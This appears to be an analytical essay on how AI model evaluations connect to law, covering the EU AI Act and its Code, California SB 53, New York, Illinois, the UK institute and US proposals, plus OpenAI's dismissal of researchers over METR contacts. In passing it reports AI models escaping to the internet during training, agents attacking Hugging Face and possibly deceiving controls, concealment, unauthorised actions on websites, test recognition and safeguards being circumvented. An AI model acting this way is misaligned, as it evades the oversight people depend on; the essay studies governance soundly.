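OpenAI accused the dismissed researchers of a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with their raising safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and say OpenAI put its own interests ahead of safety. According to the Associated Press, Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

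Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something the rules forbid, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. Outsiders would need to see the rules and the messages to judge, and the messages may contain the information OpenAI wants to protect.

The dismissals came in a bad week for OpenAI's reputation on safety. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that David Robinson, who had led the writing of the company's safety reports, resigned and said AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough. But OpenAI didn't end its work with METR, which on 22 October published its findings about weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring systems.

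The dispute may still affect what METR can learn, because employees who aren't sure which facts they may share will probably say less, even if the company never intended that. Five days after OpenAI announced the dismissals, METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private and publish promptly, and that developers be open about redactions and limits on access. For private interviews to work, companies would also have to tell staff clearly what they may say and promise not to punish them for saying it.

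## What changes when the law requires evaluations?

METR can ask developers to let it interview their staff in private, but only a law can make them agree. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) lists eight assumptions behind the idea that audits reduce catastrophic risk. The first two are that regulation requires independent outside audits and that it requires specific action when an evaluation gives a worrying result.

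Leading companies welcomed audits in 2023, but Apollo didn't expect their goodwill to be enough. It expected conflict as models became more profitable and more dangerous, because developers would be keener to release them and auditors keener to stop them. Developers who could choose their own auditors would tend to choose cheap and lenient ones. Apollo saw similar incentives in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis, and wanted regulators to choose the auditors instead. It also wanted findings of dangerous capabilities to be grounds for stopping a release.

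The other six assumptions are about technology and cost, and they have fared unevenly:

| Apollo's assumption in 2023 | How it looked in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Researchers can make progress on alignment by studying current models, and no sudden jump will fool every test at once | Still open. Testers catch a lot of bad behaviour, but models often recognise tests |
| Auditing isn't too expensive | Holds so far. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, which is little compared with the cost of training leading models |
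| Models can't escape before anyone audits them | Doubtful. A model in training at OpenAI reached the internet in September |
| Only a few organisations can build the most powerful models | Mostly holds. The experts who drafted the European rules expected them to cover 5 to 15 developers |
| Researchers get much better at understanding what goes on inside models | Some progress. Anthropic found internal signs of concealment in early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, even where the model's written reasoning was ambiguous |
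| Developers don't train models to pass the audits | Outsiders can't easily check, though European rules now restrict it |

### Reporting a danger and stopping a release

A law can require a developer to report its test results without giving anyone the power to block a release. Reports can still help, because customers, journalists and legislators may respond to what they read. But a developer willing to accept bad publicity can release the model anyway. A power to block doesn't depend on publicity, but it needs an official willing to use it and some rule about when to do so.

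The main arrangements differ a lot on this point:

| Arrangement | In force | Who tests | Who sees what | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | The developer and, with two exceptions, outside evaluators | The regulator gets a full report, the public at most a summary | The European Commission |
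| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | The developer | The public gets summaries, and a state office gets confidential ones about internal use | Nobody |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | The developer | Much the same as in California, but incidents go to the financial regulator | Nobody |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | The developer, while an auditor checks that it follows its own policy | The public gets the developer's safety policy | Nobody |
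| UK AI Security Institute | No law, only agreements | The institute | The developer, and the public if the institute publishes | Nobody |

### How the European rules work

The EU AI Act has special rules for the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). Signing is voluntary, but most of the relevant developers have signed.

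Before releasing a model, a company that has signed the Code has to assess at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It has to run its own tests and bring in qualified outside evaluators who don't depend on it for money, operations or management. It must give them enough time and adequate access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests, while METR's test of Claude Opus 5.5 in September took ten.

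The rule about outsiders has two exceptions. A company doesn't need outsiders if the new model is about as safe as an earlier one that has been through the process, or that was on sale before the Code came out. To qualify, the new model can't score noticeably higher on the relevant benchmarks, which normally rules out a more capable flagship model.

A company can also go ahead if it looked for qualified evaluators early and found none, for example after a public call that stayed open for 20 business days. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but the Code doesn't specify by how much. This exception could matter a lot while there are so few evaluators. The Code's simpler first draft called for sufficient independent testing before deployment and named the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, as one possible tester, according to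 The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models*.

The company also decides what counts as an acceptable risk. It defines its own risk levels, which have to be measurable, and adds a safety margin for problems such as tests that understate what a model can do. If the risk is too high by these criteria, the company may not proceed until it has reduced the risk. This is very close to the if-then commitments of 2023, except that a regulator can now ask whether the company kept its word.

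The AI Office sees much more than the public does. It gets a report with the company's reasons for going ahead, the test results, and at least five random samples of what the model did in each relevant test. Only national security laws can justify redactions. But the report isn't due until the model goes on sale, and a company acting in good faith can deliver most of it up to 15 business days later. The AI Office might not see the detailed results until three weeks after customers start using the model.

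After release, the company has to give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model for further testing. It may not retaliate against evaluators for publishing if they follow some basic rules, and it normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. These terms are better than METR's for GPT-5.6 Sol, which let OpenAI block some of METR's conclusions entirely.

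### What the Commission can do about a bad result

The most important power in the AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it, where necessary and appropriate (European Commission, *Article 93*). The Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million.

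*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds details that Apollo would have welcomed in 2023. The European Commission can appoint independent experts of its choice to evaluate a model. It can demand access to the model's weights and source code, and all the access that the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company can't watch what the testers do.

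The Commission has to consider whether an expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the past 12 months. This is a sensible check on independence, but the most experienced evaluators are also the most likely to have worked with developers recently. The rule doesn't ban such contracts, so its effect will depend largely on how strictly the Commission applies it.

In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage, for instance to health, and the developer must appear on first examination to have broken the law. A frightening test score could help show that a developer failed to deal with a risk, but it isn't enough by itself, because a company that reported the score and added reasonable safeguards might not have broken any rule.

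These powers also apply mainly to what companies sell. A developer that couldn't release a model in Europe could still sell it elsewhere or use it for its own research. The most serious accidents of 2026 happened inside companies, during training and testing. The Code covers a model's whole lifecycle, including development, but taking a product off the European market wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face.

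The European Commission doesn't seem to be in a hurry to block anything. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and explains that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". It would use its stronger powers if talking to a company wasn't enough. That may work well, since a company has more reason to cooperate if a fine could follow.

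Staffing is a bigger worry. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting asked the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. They also warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years, although they had written the rules for a handful of companies. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

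### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California nearly had a stricter law. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and required yearly outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how risky their use was. A year later he signed SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the first law of its kind in the United States.

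The text of the law, in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), mostly requires developers to publish information. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue has to publish a safety framework that explains how it sets thresholds, responds to test results and uses third parties. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it also has to publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

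The law requires the developer to state how far outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't require the developer to involve any. A large company would be embarrassed to report that it used none, which is presumably the point of the requirement. But no state official can stop a release because outside evaluators weren't involved.

SB 53 gives some force to promises that companies had made voluntarily. A large developer that breaks its own framework can now be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is only 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company the rule covers. The company can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, a few weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its broad promise to pause, and nothing in the law would have prevented that.

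The law also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but most of the categories involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and the attack on Hugging Face involved none of these. The attack could still count if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but OpenAI could dispute that. The European Code seems to fit the attack much better, because it asks for an initial report within five days of discovering a serious cybersecurity breach.

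The law gives employees who assess these risks some protection if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not if they report it to outside evaluators. It would therefore do little for someone in the position of the OpenAI researchers who lost their jobs, if the dispute was about what they had told METR.

### New York and Illinois

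New York's legislature also passed a stricter bill than the one that became law. Its first version of the RAISE Act would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's objection that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amended version, which she signed in March 2026, closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

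New York's RAISE Act is stricter in a few ways. Pozza, Scott and White point out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run the scheme and can write further rules. The office could matter more than the law's text, because its staff can tighten requirements as they learn, without waiting for the legislature.

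In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require outside audits. Under SB 315, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits don't start until January 2028, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

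This only partly satisfies Apollo's first assumption. The audit checks whether a company complies with its own standards, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. It doesn't have to determine whether the model is dangerous. A company could pass by carefully following a weak policy, or fail by sometimes falling short of an ambitious one, which gives companies a reason to promise less. The company also hires the auditor, the arrangement Apollo warned about.

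The developers don't seem to mind these laws. Anthropic supported all three, and OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A company might support a law because it is sensible, because the company already does most of what it requires, or because the alternative is a different law in each state, and all of these reasons could apply here.

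### A critic who changed his mind

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads the French AI safety centre CeSIA, wrote in 2024 that evaluations might do more harm than good. He argued that they took up people and money, and that companies could use them to look careful because no outside test had ever forced a company to do anything. Without strict red lines, he wrote, evaluations would turn into safety-washing.

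Two years later Segerie's organisation was running evaluations for the EU AI Act. He said the Act had finally introduced legal boundaries, so evaluations now had "teeth (at least on paper)". He had changed his mind less about testing itself than about what would happen after a bad result.

His change of mind is reasonable, but the Act gives him only part of what he had asked for. A regulator can now take a model off the European market. But each developer, rather than the legislature, sets its own red lines, and the AI Office has to decide whether they are good enough. His organisation also has a stake in the system now. He may be right, but someone with no part in the system would be a more persuasive witness to how well it works. Better evidence would be a case in which an evaluation done for the Act led a company to change or delay a model.

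### Testing by agreement in Britain

The UK AI Security Institute can't require a developer to hand over a model. The chairs of the European Code noted that it "does not even have regulation to enforce", but they cited it as an example of how to hire. It has its own recruitment team, pays technical staff far more than the government usually does, and has attracted people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It already has more than 100 technical staff, about the size the chairs wanted for the Commission's safety unit.

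A government can learn a lot about frontier models without a law requiring evaluations. Cooperation may even be easier without one, since developers have less to fear from a tester that can't fine them. The institute helped test the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, and it found and reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on real websites.

The weakness of the British approach is that it relies on companies continuing to agree to testing. They have had good reason to, because the institute gives them free expert testing and good publicity. A company that expected a very bad result would have less reason to invite the institute in, and the institute couldn't insist. If it did find something alarming, it could warn the company, ministers and perhaps the public, but somebody else would have to act.

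### Washington in 2026

The United States has no federal law that requires evaluations, but its government used export controls to force a leading model, Claude Fable 5, off the market in June 2026, after Amazon found a way around the model's safeguards. The European Commission isn't known to have forced a leading model off the market under the AI Act. The US government already had the power to block the model, but there was no published standard for when to use it, and Anthropic had no obvious way to know in advance what would count as safe enough.

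That month, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called for a law with such a standard, comparing frontier models to aircraft. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would have to test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the others. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release.

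The power would cover only those four risks and would come with protections against political favouritism. Amodei thinks stricter rules may become necessary if AI systems start to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft.

He also says Anthropic hadn't asked for this earlier because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. A detailed law could have produced pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws requiring companies to disclose their tests and incidents, hoping the evidence would help legislators write better rules later. By 2026 he thought Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability had settled the question.

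Waiting for evidence is sensible if legislators can act quickly once they have it. But Amodei himself says that Congress can take several years to act, and that another year or two of progress might be enough for what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". If he is right about both, legislators who wait for clear evidence could pass a law after the models it was meant for already exist.

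The bill Anthropic took to Congress seems to have been weaker than the proposals in the essay. Politico published a confidential version in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not have needed a licence, although Amodei had wanted the government to authorise private evaluators. The government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite this part to be more precise. Safety advocates complained that the bill was weaker than the main one already before Congress.

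The standard of proof is the most serious of these problems. A government that had to prove an imminent catastrophe could not have blocked a model on evidence as unclear as Anthropic's biology tests of Claude Opus 4. The standard would work better for cybersecurity, where test results can be clearer.

Meanwhile, the companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump in September, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

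Auditors who start before the standards are ready may have little to check a company against except its own policy, as in Illinois. The accord could still lead to audits sooner than any law, since the first Illinois audits are more than a year away. But the companies can choose their auditors, and a voluntary commitment gives nobody the power to stop a release if an audit goes badly.

### Did evaluators make these laws possible?

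Supporters of evaluation often count these laws among its achievements, and they have good evidence that evaluators and company policies shaped what the laws require. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but their reporting wasn't consistent enough to protect the public. The law requires much the same things that METR had asked companies to write down in 2023. This is roughly the path that Karnofsky and Hubinger had hoped for, although the law left out the requirement to stop.

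The European Code draws even more on the field's work. It tells testers to guard against sandbagging, to try fine-tuning and better scaffolding, and to match the effort that a malicious user might make. Those instructions would have been hard to write before people had spent years running such tests. METR also helped companies apply the Code with its *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template that any developer can copy for free.

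It is much less clear that evaluators created the political will. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ARC's evaluations team was recruiting, though the rules for general-purpose models came later. Legislators in Europe and California decided which models to cover by the computing power used in training, which didn't require any test results. According to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the sponsors of SB 53 were Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. All three are advocacy groups, and none is known for testing models.

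SB 1047 is probably the best evidence that the will to regulate AI came from something other than test results. Legislators passed the bill, which went further than SB 53, in 2024, when published tests still mostly found that models couldn't cause a catastrophe. The alarming results came later, in 2025 and 2026. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. More test results might have changed his mind, but he objected at least partly to which models it covered.

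The role of evaluations is harder to determine in 2026. Amodei credits the discovery of what Mythos Preview could do, which came partly from Anthropic's own testing. But security experts would soon have noticed the model's ability to find flaws in real software, even if no one had run anything called an evaluation. The accidents that summer also gave politicians something to react to.

Evaluators may even have made weaker laws easier to pass. Once every large developer had a safety policy, Governor Newsom, who disliked SB 1047, could sign a bill requiring companies to publish their policies and fairly call it progress. Without those policies, California might have ended up with a stricter law or with none. Interviews with Newsom's staff and the legislators who voted for both bills could show which was more likely.
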